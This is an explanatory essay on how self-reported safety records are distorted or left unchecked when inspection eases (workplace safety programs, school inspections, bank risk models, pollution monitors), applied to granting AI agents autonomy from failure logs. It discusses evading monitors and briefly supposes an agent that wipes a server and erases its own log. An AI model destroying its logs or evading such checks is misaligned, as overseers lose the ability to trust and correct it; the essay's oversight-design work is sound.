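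During these visits, OSHA staff are supposed to verify the injury rates, interview workers and walk through the plant, which should make the program much safer than a threshold rule based on a team's own log. But *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (GAO, 2009) found that in almost 80 percent of cases, OSHA's regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records, so staff couldn't verify the rates properly.

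GAO also looked at all 30 sites in the program where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay until their next scheduled review. Five withdrew, OSHA put five on a year's probation, and three were still awaiting the results of investigations. One of the 17 had three separate deaths in about five years. Another site kept its Star status even though inspectors found ten violations connected with a death, seven of them serious and one involving discrepancies in the injury log.

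In 2007, 12 percent of sites had a three-year average injury rate above their industry's. One reported a rate of 10.0, against an industry average of 2.4. The employers reported these rates themselves, and OSHA's head office didn't check whether its regions acted on them, so this was weak oversight rather than gaming. The weak oversight may even have led employers to report more honestly, because an employer that can admit to a high rate and keep its exemption has less reason to hide injuries.

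There were also signs of gaming. Some workers told GAO that managers used the program's injury-rate requirement to pressure them not to report injuries. Of the sampled sites with data, 35 percent had reported injury rates to OSHA that differed from the rates OSHA staff noted on visits. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. But GAO doesn't say how many of the discrepancies made the employer's record look better, so the 35 percent can't be treated as a rate of underreporting.

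Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found many of the same problems. Of 1,834 participants, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average. OSHA had cited another 79 for violations after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals, and 55 of these kept their status unchanged. A site with high rates could stay in the program for up to six years, because OSHA's policy allowed three or four years before requiring action and then two more for the site to bring its rates down.

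OSHA replied that injury rates are only one factor it considers and that a site with an above-average rate isn't necessarily failing its workers. That is a reasonable defense of a single bad year, especially at a small site, but a weaker one when a site has six bad years in a program meant to recognize exemplary employers.

The inspector general also compared the injury rates in OSHA's national summary with other documents, using a sample that the auditors selected by judgment. The summary differed by half or more from what OSHA's staff had found on visits for 38 of 63 sites, and from the employers' own annual reports for 31 of 69 sites. Employers can't have caused the mismatch between what they reported and what OSHA wrote down, so poor record-keeping at OSHA, rather than cheating by employers, probably explains much of the problem. The agency kept its data in at least 11 databases, which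 had different counts of the sites in the program.

OSHA told Congress that participants' injury rates averaged 52 percent below those of their industries. Even accurate figures wouldn't show that the program made sites safer, because it admits sites that already have low rates. GAO pointed out that OSHA had never compared participating sites with similar sites outside the program. A survey OSHA had commissioned didn't help settle the question, because only 34 percent of participants completed it.

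### Deaths recorded under another company's name

Many participating sites use contractors, whose employees may do some of the most dangerous work. When one of these employees dies on the job, the contractor must tell OSHA, but it might not mention that the death happened at a participating site. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017) examined whether OSHA could find that out on its own.

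OSHA often couldn't tell which contractors worked at participating sites. About 12 percent of participants didn't have to name their contractors. In one region, 11 of 75 sampled sites gave incomplete or unreliable information. One of these sites reported that 1,478 contract workers had worked more than two million hours, but it named none of the companies that employed them. OSHA later obtained a list of 97 companies. Even when sites named their contractors, OSHA didn't enter the names into a system that its local offices could search.

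The audit showed that OSHA could miss deaths in this way, but it did not find any that OSHA had missed. OSHA had properly followed up on all 23 participants that reported a death or catastrophe between July 2013 and September 2016. The complaint that led to the audit proved unfounded, because the contract worker it concerned had died at a site that wasn't in the program.

### Schools that inspectors stopped visiting

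From 2012 to 2020, English primary and secondary schools with the top grade, "outstanding", were exempt from routine inspection. Inspectors from Ofsted, the national schools inspectorate, had awarded the grade, so schools had much less control over their record than hospitals or factories did. Ofsted still used exam results, staffing data and complaints to assess the risk at each exempt school, and it could inspect a school that gave cause for concern.

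This monitoring caught many schools that no longer deserved the grade. About 1,900 of the roughly 3,900 schools rated outstanding at the start lost the grade during the exemption, usually after a risk assessment prompted an inspection. But about 1,400 kept it for the whole eight years without an inspection, according to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022).

When routine inspections resumed, Ofsted fully reinspected about 370 formerly exempt schools in the 2021–22 school year. Only 17 percent kept their outstanding rating, while 62 percent were rated good and 21 percent received one of the two lower grades. Their last inspections had been more than 13 years earlier, on average. Ofsted had assessed their risk many times in between but had never found enough concern in their data to visit.

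The table compares the reinspected schools with all schools of the same kind at their most recent inspection.

| | Number of schools | Outstanding | Good | Lower grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly exempt primary schools | 266 | 14% | 65% | 21% |
| All primary schools | 16,644 | 15% | 74% | 10% |
| Formerly exempt secondary schools | 105 | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| All secondary schools | 3,325 | 18% | 62% | 20% |

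The formerly exempt primary schools were no more likely to be graded outstanding than primary schools in general, and about twice as likely to have one of the lower grades. Their old grade had become almost useless for predicting their new one, though it was a little more useful for secondary schools.

Ofsted cautions that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately started with the schools that had gone longest without an inspection. Schools inspected more recently may do better. But Ofsted also made shorter visits to 130 formerly exempt schools, most of which it had last inspected since September 2015, and at 59 percent of them it found signs that the school might no longer be outstanding.

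Selection also works in the opposite direction, because schools that had obviously deteriorated should already have lost the grade after a risk assessment. The 370 were the schools whose data still looked acceptable, which makes it more worrying that so few kept the grade.

Much of the drop may have causes other than worse teaching. Ofsted had changed its criteria, and 82 percent of the exempt schools had never been inspected under either of the two latest sets. About a fifth had earned their grade in a lighter type of inspection used between 2006 and 2009. FFT Education Datalab (2022) concluded that inspection had become tougher for primary schools. Some schools had probably also been lucky to get their original grade.

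FFT Education Datalab also looked at 104 formerly outstanding secondary schools, of which 26 kept the grade. Inspectors had no recent exam results because the pandemic had canceled exams in 2020 and 2021. The 2022 results later showed a fairly clear relationship between pupils' progress and the new grades. That suggests the new grades reflected real differences between the schools, but it doesn't suggest that the schools with lower grades had declined since their previous inspection.

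Schools Week reports that Amanda Spielman, then chief inspector, said the results "show that removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better". The evidence supports that statement, but not the stronger claim that the exemption made schools worse. Testing that claim would require a comparison with similar schools that had kept their routine inspections. Special schools and nurseries kept theirs, but they differ from ordinary schools in many other ways. The Department for Education (2022) gave simpler reasons for ending the exemption: parents lacked up-to-date information, and schools went without the challenge of regular inspection.

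### Banks that measure their own risk

Large banks trade portfolios of stocks, bonds and other assets for profit. Regulators make them keep capital, which is money from the bank's owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of these portfolios. Regulators let the banks calculate that risk with their own models.

The usual measure is *value at risk*. A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99 percent level expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. A lower reported risk saves the bank capital, so regulators count exceptions to discourage it from reporting too little. The required capital is roughly

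capital = k × average reported value at risk over the past 60 days

where the value at risk covers a ten-day period and k depends on the number of exceptions in the past year.

| Zone | Exceptions in a year | k | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | No special scrutiny of its model |
| Yellow | 5–9 | Between 3 and 4 | Must prove that its model is sound |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | Regulator considers the model inaccurate and may suspend its use |

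This is also a threshold rule, but unlike the server company, the bank has to make a prediction, which is tested against the market every trading day. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $50 million but it reports $40 million. If its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, it should expect about eight exceptions instead of 2.5 in a year of 250 trading days. Its chance of staying in the green zone falls from about 89 percent to about 11 percent.

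The count is much worse at detecting brief underreporting. If the same bank underreports for only one quarter, it still has about a 66 percent chance of finishing the year in the green zone. A bank short of capital may need relief for only a few months, until it can raise money more cheaply.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks behave this way. They collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Accurate models would produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks' overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but they averaged 0.09 from 2002 through 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

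When a bank's own capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it also had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. Taking more risk wouldn't explain this, because a bank with an accurate model would report the higher risk and still have one exception in 100 days. Begley and colleagues calculate that the bank with lower capital was underreporting its risk by about 20 percent. The average capital charge in their sample was about $1.67 billion in 2008, so a 20 percent saving would be worth roughly $330 million.

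The banks with falling capital may simply have had models that performed poorly in the crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank in the green zone can avoid extra scrutiny by reporting cautiously, whereas a bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose. The quality of a bank's model shouldn't change abruptly at that line, yet banks on the yellow side averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 on the green side.

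That comparison is suggestive but rests on only 24 observations from the yellow side. A bank that has just had five exceptions may also have a worse model than one that has had three. The gap stayed almost as large when Begley and colleagues looked only at banks close to the line, so a difference in model quality is less likely to explain all of it. They couldn't observe anyone deciding to underreport.

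Later research supports their interpretation. Using a larger dataset, Sizova also found evidence of underreporting. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) examines the choices banks make when they build their models, such as how much past data to use. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a softer simulation method reported lower risk but had higher actual risk. Each choice could be defended on technical grounds, so a regulator would find it hard to call any of them false.

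### Gaming, weak oversight and decline

These programs went wrong in different ways, which call for different remedies. Gaming makes the record inaccurate, so someone has to check it. Where oversight is weak, the record may accurately show a problem that nobody acts on, and more checking won't help unless somebody also enforces the rules. If performance declines after the checks stop, a once-accurate record goes out of date, and only a new inspection will reveal the decline. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each.

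| Program | Gaming | Weak oversight | Decline after checks eased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and ambulance star ratings | Strong evidence that it happened; its full extent is unknown | Strong: no systematic audit, and known offenders continued | Not measured |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Some: workers' accounts and unexplained discrepancies | Strong: two audits found sites that stayed despite poor records | Not measured |
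| Outstanding schools | None reported | Strong: 1,400 schools went eight years without inspection | Plausible, but tougher standards could explain much of it |
| Banks' risk models | Fairly strong statistical evidence; intent is inferred | Some: penalties often came too late to deter | Doesn't apply, because the daily test continued |

Weak oversight is the most consistent finding. It can occur even when the people under inspection are honest, because exemptions are meant to let inspectors spend their time elsewhere.

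The evidence shows that people distort records when a lot depends on them, but no evaluation measures how much distortion the prospect of less inspection causes on its own. Star ratings combined that prospect with the threat of dismissal, banks gained mainly by saving capital, and nobody compared OSHA's participants with similar employers that had no exemption to protect.

### What carries over to AI systems

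The most direct parallel concerns the people who have to take the exemption away. OSHA's head office set its regions yearly targets for recruiting new sites (279 in 2008). Removing existing sites would have shrunk a program that the agency was trying to expand. A company that aims to free a certain number of agents from review in a year puts its managers in a similar position. They may leave an agent unsupervised even if its log clearly shows too many failures.

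The English school exemption also shows a risk in updating an AI system. During those years, many schools became academies, which are publicly funded schools outside local government control. Each was legally a new school, but government policy let it inherit its predecessor's exemption. Many schools also changed their head teacher. The server company would be doing much the same if it replaced the model behind its agent and kept the old agent's autonomy, but it might replace the model several times a year.

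An agent may hand part of a job to another agent or to an outside company's software. If that part fails, the failure may appear only in the other system's log, just as a contractor might report a death without naming the exempt site where it happened. The server company could avoid OSHA's problem by giving each job an ID number that every system involved has to record.

The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI systems, because the stakes differ. The ambulance results, for example, don't imply that a third of engineering teams will alter their logs. Ambulance managers could lose their jobs over a single published number, and a weakly capitalized bank could save hundreds of millions of dollars. A team that wants fewer plans to review usually has much less at stake, although a company seeking permission to run driverless taxis may have more.

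Many AI systems also take less work to check than workplaces or schools. An OSHA visit to a new site takes three to five people about four days, and Ofsted had thousands of schools to cover, so both had a practical reason to skip organizations with good records. A company can often run its agent on a fresh set of test tasks overnight. Exempting an AI system completely therefore saves less work, at least where the tests resemble the system's real work. It saves more for systems such as self-driving cars, which have to be tested on real roads.

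Complaints are less likely to expose failures by an AI system than failures at a hospital, workplace or school. Patients and their families exposed the failings at Mid Staffordshire, injured workers can call OSHA, and parents can write to Ofsted. A customer who gets the wrong refund from an agent will probably complain too, but if the agent damages a backup on an internal server, the damage may go unnoticed outside the team.

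## Checking records and making honest reporting pay

When outsiders are unlikely to notice an agent's failures, the company itself has to look for any that are missing from the log. It needs a second source of information that the team doesn't control, because even a careful reading of the log won't reveal them.

### Estimating failures that nobody listed

Suppose the agent's log contains 40 failures for the year. The customer support desk keeps its own list of 30 failures, and 12 of them are also in the log. The log therefore caught 12 of the 30 failures the support desk knew about, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all failures, its 40 entries are 40 percent of the total:

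estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different failures, so an estimated 42 are on neither. Ecologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. The estimate here is rough because only 12 failures are on both lists, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 140.

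Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, applied the method to Sweden's work injuries in 2013. Employers there must report injuries to a national register, and workers can also report them directly to an insurer. The register recorded 70,063 injuries and the insurer recorded 44,075, with 31,189 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 99,000, so about 16,000 injuries were on neither list. (The paper's text gives the missing number as 13,522, but its percentages fit the higher figure.) Injuries that didn't lead to hospital or specialist care were missing from both lists 18 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for injuries that put the worker in hospital.

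The formula assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other failure to be on the second. In practice, both sources tend to record the same conspicuous events, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the agent really failed 100 times, in 50 public outages and 50 data errors that were hard to notice. The log has 35 outages and 5 data errors, and the support desk has 25 outages and 5 data errors. The lists are as long as before, but they would share about 18 failures instead of 12, and the estimate would drop to about 67.

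A case's presence on one list can also cause it to be added to the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where the doctor who writes a death certificate has probably heard that the death was work-related if the police and labor inspectors already know about it. At the server company, engineers might log some failures only because the support desk forwarded a complaint, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if engineers instead skip the log when a support ticket already exists, because the overlap is then too small.

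Sorting the failures by type helps in principle, but here the two lists would share at most one data error, too few for an estimate. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease-counting studies, recommends at least three sources, because it's impossible to tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. Only one study in the review used three.

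A simpler option is for a company to have somebody outside the team pick tasks at random and check what happened in each. A task that caused a subtle data error is then as likely to be picked as one that caused an outage, although the checker still has to recognize the error. The federal hospital study used the same approach when it compared incident reports with the charts of randomly chosen patients.

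News coverage is a poor second source for checking a safety record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 driverless-car incidents from the media-based AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California. The two series were only weakly related, and the database's reports appeared an average of 170 days after the events.

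### Patterns that honest records rarely show

A company or regulator with many records can also check whether too many results fall just inside the limit. Suppose 200 teams each have an agent that averages five failures in 1,000 tasks, and the rule allows at most two. With honest reporting, about 17 logs would show two failures and about 28 would show three. If every team with three, four or five failures deleted enough of them from its log to leave two, about 115 logs would show two failures and none would show three. Real agents vary in quality, so nobody knows exactly how many logs should show two failures, but that variation alone wouldn't produce a sudden drop between two and three.

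*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found a cluster like this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, and only 7 percent were above it.

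Independent engineers measured the same chimneys again, because factories that cleaned up just enough to comply could also produce such a cluster. Only 19 percent of the engineers' readings were in that narrow band, and 59 percent were above the limit. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to invent a figure just under the limit than to measure, even at a clean factory.

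A log with serious failures but hardly any minor ones is suspicious too, since serious failures are harder to hide. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) describes this pattern among US construction workers. According to CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, the injury figures come from employers' reports and the death figures from a national census of fatal injuries. States with few reported injuries also tended to have lower injury benefits and weaker unions, so workers there had less to gain from reporting an injury and less protection if they reported one.

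Differences between countries are far larger. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship between Free Press and Under-Reporting of Non-Fatal Occupational Injuries*, compared official figures from 39 countries. About one in six recorded work injuries in Kyrgyzstan was fatal, compared with about one in 1,900 in the United Kingdom. Kyrgyz jobs may be more dangerous, but a gap that large must come mostly from minor injuries missing from the record. Deaths also made up a larger share of recorded injuries in countries with less press freedom, even after adjustment for national income and several other factors.

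Some researchers use the ratio to estimate unreported injuries. *Global-, regional- and country-level estimates of the work-related burden of diseases* estimates each country's injuries from its reported deaths, assuming that between 0.06 and 0.11 percent of injuries are fatal, as in selected European countries. A country with 100 reported deaths would then have between 91,000 and 167,000 injuries.

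*Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (Morando, 2025) does something similar for cars. It assumes that crashes become steadily rarer as they get more severe and that severe ones are more likely to enter the data. On these assumptions, about 77 percent of rear-end crashes that damage only property go unreported. The recorded crashes alone can't fully confirm the assumed pattern.

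The server company could compare how many near misses each team reports per serious failure. An unusually low ratio would be a good reason to inspect a team's work, but it wouldn't prove concealment, because some agents may fail rarely but seriously. Once teams know about the comparison, they can raise their ratio by logging trivial near misses.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

People can also improve a record by changing what they do during a check. Many US monitoring sites have measured particle pollution only every sixth day to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates before each year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

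Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent readings had approached the legal limit. No ordinary cause of pollution follows a six-day cycle. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and where a site measured every sixth day, the gap disappeared when its monitor was retired.

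Zou couldn't identify who was cutting pollution on those days. Local governments probably contributed, since cities were 10 percent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less on days when the monitors ran. Every reading could still be accurate. If the server company audited its agent in the first week of each quarter, the team could likewise assign its best engineers to that week.

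The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger average differences between days when monitoring sites were offline and days when they were running. Fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on offline days at sites that monitor every third day, and about 4 percent higher at sites that monitor daily. Accounting for this difference would move 18 percent of the sites with worse air on offline days from meeting the air standard to failing it.

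A daily site has no scheduled days off, so the 4 percent gap raises the possibility that local agencies switch monitors off when they expect bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a test of whether shutdowns coincide with forecasts of poor air. Heat waves could also produce such a gap by raising pollution and breaking equipment at the same time. The inspector general found no proof of malice at any particular site. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the schedule and to screen its monitors regularly against other measurements.

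### Automatic monitors in China

Local officials in China could improve their air pollution figures directly, because they ran the monitoring stations, and the central government judged them partly on the results. When the government automated the stations, the reported concentration of coarse particles rose by 35 percent at once and stayed higher, according to *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022). The 35 percent estimate is based on 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and just after automation.

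Cities automated on different days, so a national change in the weather or the economy can't explain the jump. Earlier underreporting is the most natural explanation for a jump this large, though new instruments may read somewhat differently from old ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after automation, which suggests people had been protecting themselves too little.

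Automation didn't end the manipulation. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) describe officials spraying water near the sensors and, in Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms that it selected and paid, so local governments could no longer hire or fire the people who ran their monitors.

Cities could still offer other work to the firms running their monitors. After the reform, the chance that a city gave its monitoring firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. Once a city had signed one, the pollution its stations reported fell, while satellite measurements showed no change. Inspectors also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometers of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities, collusion undid between 65 and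 130 percent of the improvement from the reform.

The researchers inferred collusion from these patterns without observing any deals. Cities also chose when to sign contracts, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. But the increase in contracts came only from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted, as one would expect if leaders wanted better figures to help their careers.

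### Paying auditors from a common fund

Duflo and colleagues ran such an experiment in Gujarat with 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories kept the old system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common fund, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit cost.
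- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

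The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings. This is the strongest evidence in this field that better checking improves both the record and the conduct it describes.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Some false reporting also survived. Under the new system, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings. These certified auditors were measuring chimneys with standard equipment, whereas an auditor of AI agents may have to decide whether software is subtly wrong.

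### Immunity for prompt reports

Independent checks cover only part of the work, so a company also needs its staff to report what they see. US aviation has a system for encouraging this. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had reached only that airline's pilots.

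The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to their own regulator, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find a violation using other evidence, but it waives the fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

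Immunity helps when people underreport out of fear. It does much less about failures that nobody notices or that staff don't regard as failures, which seem to explain most of the missing hospital reports. The aviation program also has a different purpose from a threshold rule. Its reports reveal hazards, but they can't be used to calculate a reliable failure rate because they are voluntary.

A threshold rule makes immunity harder to offer, because the team mainly fears losing its agent's chance of autonomy. Protecting engineers from discipline doesn't remove the motive to hide failures if reported failures still count against the limit. But if they don't count, a team with a terrible agent can pass by reporting every failure. The company can avoid both problems by basing promotion only on failures found in random checks, whether or not the team has reported them. Voluntary reports then don't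 reduce the agent's chance of promotion, and the company can use them to fix the agent.

### Penalties for hiding failures

A team should lose more for concealing a failure than for having one. Suppose autonomy is worth $200,000 to a team and one more failure would put it over the limit. If one hidden failure in ten is discovered, it takes a penalty of $2 million to deter the team from hiding that failure. If random checks raise the chance of discovery to one in two, $400,000 is enough. Few companies could fine a team even that much, but a company can put the team's agent back under full review and make the team wait a year before trying again for autonomy.

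High penalties can also discourage people from admitting a failure they have already concealed. An engineer who left a failure out of the record in March has no reason to admit it in June if the punishment is the same whether she confesses or gets caught. The penalty for a late confession should therefore be lower than the penalty for getting caught, but higher than the penalty for a prompt report.

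Penalties work best against deleted entries and other provable lies. They work poorly against easy task mixes and favorable definitions, because nobody has to lie to produce those. They can also punish honest mistakes, so the company should reserve the heaviest penalties for people it can prove knew about a failure.

### Rules to settle before the work begins

The company can prevent much of the remaining gaming by writing down, before the qualifying period begins, what counts as a failure and how many tasks of each type the agent must do. But it should keep the dates of its checks secret, unlike the EPA's monitoring days.

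Even with a fixed task mix, a dispatcher can give the agent the easiest jobs of each type. Software can prevent this by randomly assigning jobs to the agent or to human engineers, after somebody removes the ones that are too dangerous for the agent. The engineers then get a comparable set of jobs, so the company also learns whether the agent fails more often than people do. But the team may label awkward jobs "too dangerous" to keep them out of the draw, so the agent shouldn't gain autonomy over any kind of job that the team excluded.

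### Logs outside the team's control

Automatic logging can record some failures that an engineer might not write down. Software can save the agent's original plan, the version that ran and the result. If the first two differ, the log shows that the engineer changed something. It won't always show whether the change corrected an error, and the software won't detect a wrong answer that looks normal.

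A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate more directly by planting known faults in a test environment. If the reviewers catch 19 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 95 percent, and a clean log is weak evidence of how the agent would do without them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

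Automatic recording offers little protection if the team can edit the log, so an outside organization should hold a copy. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents. One would certify facts about an agent, such as the level of autonomy it is allowed, and could revoke the certificate. Another would let people or other agents report incidents. These are proposals for research, and their effect on honest reporting is untested.

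The Chinese firms show why the record keeper shouldn't sell anything else to the company it monitors. Fisman and colleagues suggest the government may have allowed such deals partly because firms might not have wanted the monitoring contracts without them. A well-paid keeper would need side business less, though higher pay alone doesn't guarantee honesty.

Outsiders also need to know how much a system is used. Abraham and colleagues point out that a raw incident count can rise or fall with risk, use, or people's willingness to report. They could calculate crash rates for driverless cars because California had published test mileage. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the leading tools on GitHub. If developers published the number of tasks by type, outsiders could account for growth in use and changes in task mix, but not for failures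 missing from the record.

### Random review after promotion

Review should continue at a low level after an agent earns its autonomy. Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks a month and an outside reviewer checks a random 50. At ten minutes a task and $100 an hour, the review costs about $830 a month, and checking every task would cost about $16,700. If engineers have been silently fixing the agent's errors and its true failure rate is 2 percent, the reviewer has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure within three months. At a rate of 0.5 percent, the chance is 53 percent.

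This also keeps the chance of discovery from falling when the reviews end, and it shows whether the work has become harder or an update has made the agent worse. A small sample will still miss most rare disasters. The table lists what each rule can and can't do.

| Rule | Distortion it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for prompt reports | Underreporting out of fear | Failures that staff don't notice or don't recognize |
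| Higher penalties for concealment | Deliberate omissions and false entries | Easy task mixes; defensible judgment calls |
| Definitions fixed in advance | Changing what counts after seeing the results | Narrow definitions from the start; misclassified events |
| Task mix fixed in advance | Records full of easy types of task | Picking the easiest jobs of each type |
| Random assignment of tasks | Picking easy jobs | Excluding hard jobs from the draw; silent fixes |
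| Automatic logs with an outside keeper | Unlogged failures, deleted entries and silent fixes | Errors that software can't recognize; a keeper with other interests |
| Published exposure | Hiding growth in use or a change in task mix | Missing failures |
| Random review after promotion | Extra care that stops once the agent qualifies | Rare failures outside the sample; inattentive reviewers |

### Four practical objections

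Partial checking can save money, which matters because many companies will say that all this costs too much. In air monitoring, by Zou's figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement, so the roughly 600 six-day sites together saved about $12 million a year. The savings don't depend on announcing the dates. Surprise checks may cost more to organize at monitoring stations, where staff have to collect filters by hand, but software can pick an agent's tasks at random for almost nothing. The main expense is the reviewer's time, which a company can limit by checking more of the risky tasks and fewer of the routine ones.

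Companies also object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets. An agent's logs may contain customers' data, security weaknesses or clues to how the product works, which is a fair reason not to publish every entry but a weaker reason to withhold the number of tasks and failures. An outside auditor can read the details in confidence and publish the totals, much as NASA removes names before sharing pilots' reports. The public then has to trust the auditor's classifications, so a second auditor should recheck a random sample.

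A duty to report everything could bury serious failures under trivial ones. California dropped its disengagement reports partly because manufacturers complained about reporting routine takeovers. But a high reporting cutoff loses information about minor failures, which are already the most likely to go missing. Companies can record minor events automatically, have people read only a random sample of them, and send every serious event to a person. The sorting can then be gamed, so the sample should include events that the software called trivial.

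The strongest objection to automatic logs is that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor crashes and 20 severe ones, and the data are lost in 2 percent of the minor crashes and 30 percent of the severe ones. The record then shows 98 minor crashes and 14 severe ones. The total is only 7 percent too low, but the count of severe crashes, which matters more, is 30 percent too low. Similarly, an AI agent that wipes a server can erase the log stored on it.

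Companies can treat missing reports as a warning. If a car starts a trip and never reports its end, the trip should count as a possible crash until somebody finds the car. Companies can also check police and insurance records, which are most likely to exist for severe crashes, where the car's own data are least reliable. An agent's log should go to a separate machine that the agent can't change, along with a regular signal whose absence shows that logging has stopped. Lost connections will cause false alarms, but investigating them is better than overlooking the worst failures.

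### Should a good record earn autonomy at all?

Some people would stop using safety records to decide how much autonomy an AI system gets. The best argument for this is that people report more honestly when nothing depends on the record. Hospitals and banks distorted figures that carried large rewards or penalties, and even good checks in Gujarat left some false reports. A company could instead base autonomy on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. It might always let an agent edit draft documents alone and always require approval before the agent deletes a database, regardless of the agent's record. Engineers could then report mistakes without putting the agent's autonomy at risk, and the company could use their reports only for repairs.

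Banning the use of safety records to grant autonomy works well for the most dangerous tasks, where no realistic record could justify the risk. It is less convincing for the many tasks of intermediate risk, because the company still has to know whether the agent is reliable enough to be useful. Past results also influence how much autonomy people give an agent when there is no formal rule. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval about twice as often as new users, though no set threshold required it. A ban could therefore replace a visible rule with private impressions that nobody can audit. It would also remove a reason to improve the agent.

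Others would let a record count only if someone independent has verified it. The best evidence for this position comes from Gujarat, where changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors led to more honest reports and less pollution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends a similar "trust but verify" approach to the most advanced AI models, with third-party evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm after release. It doesn't propose a rule for granting agents autonomy, but the same reasoning applies when a developer supplies the evidence for its own product.

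Independent verification is expensive, and the Chinese contracts show that formal independence may not last. For some AI work, outsiders may also be unable to tell success from failure. Supporters could reply that if no outsider can recognize an agent's failures at a task, its team probably can't either, and the agent shouldn't do that task unsupervised. This is consistent, but it would rule out autonomy for much of the difficult work that companies most want to hand over.

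A third approach is to reward reporting itself. A random check can measure how completely a team reports, using the same numbers as capture–recapture:

reporting rate = failures found by the checker that the team had already logged / all failures found by the checker

If the 30 failures in the earlier example had come from a random check, the team's reporting rate would be 12 / 30, or 40 percent. The company might require 80 percent before it considers an agent for promotion. The team can't know which tasks the checker will pick, so its safest strategy is to look for failures everywhere and log them all. Unlike a limit on reported failures, this requirement gives an engineer who finds a third failure a reason to log it.

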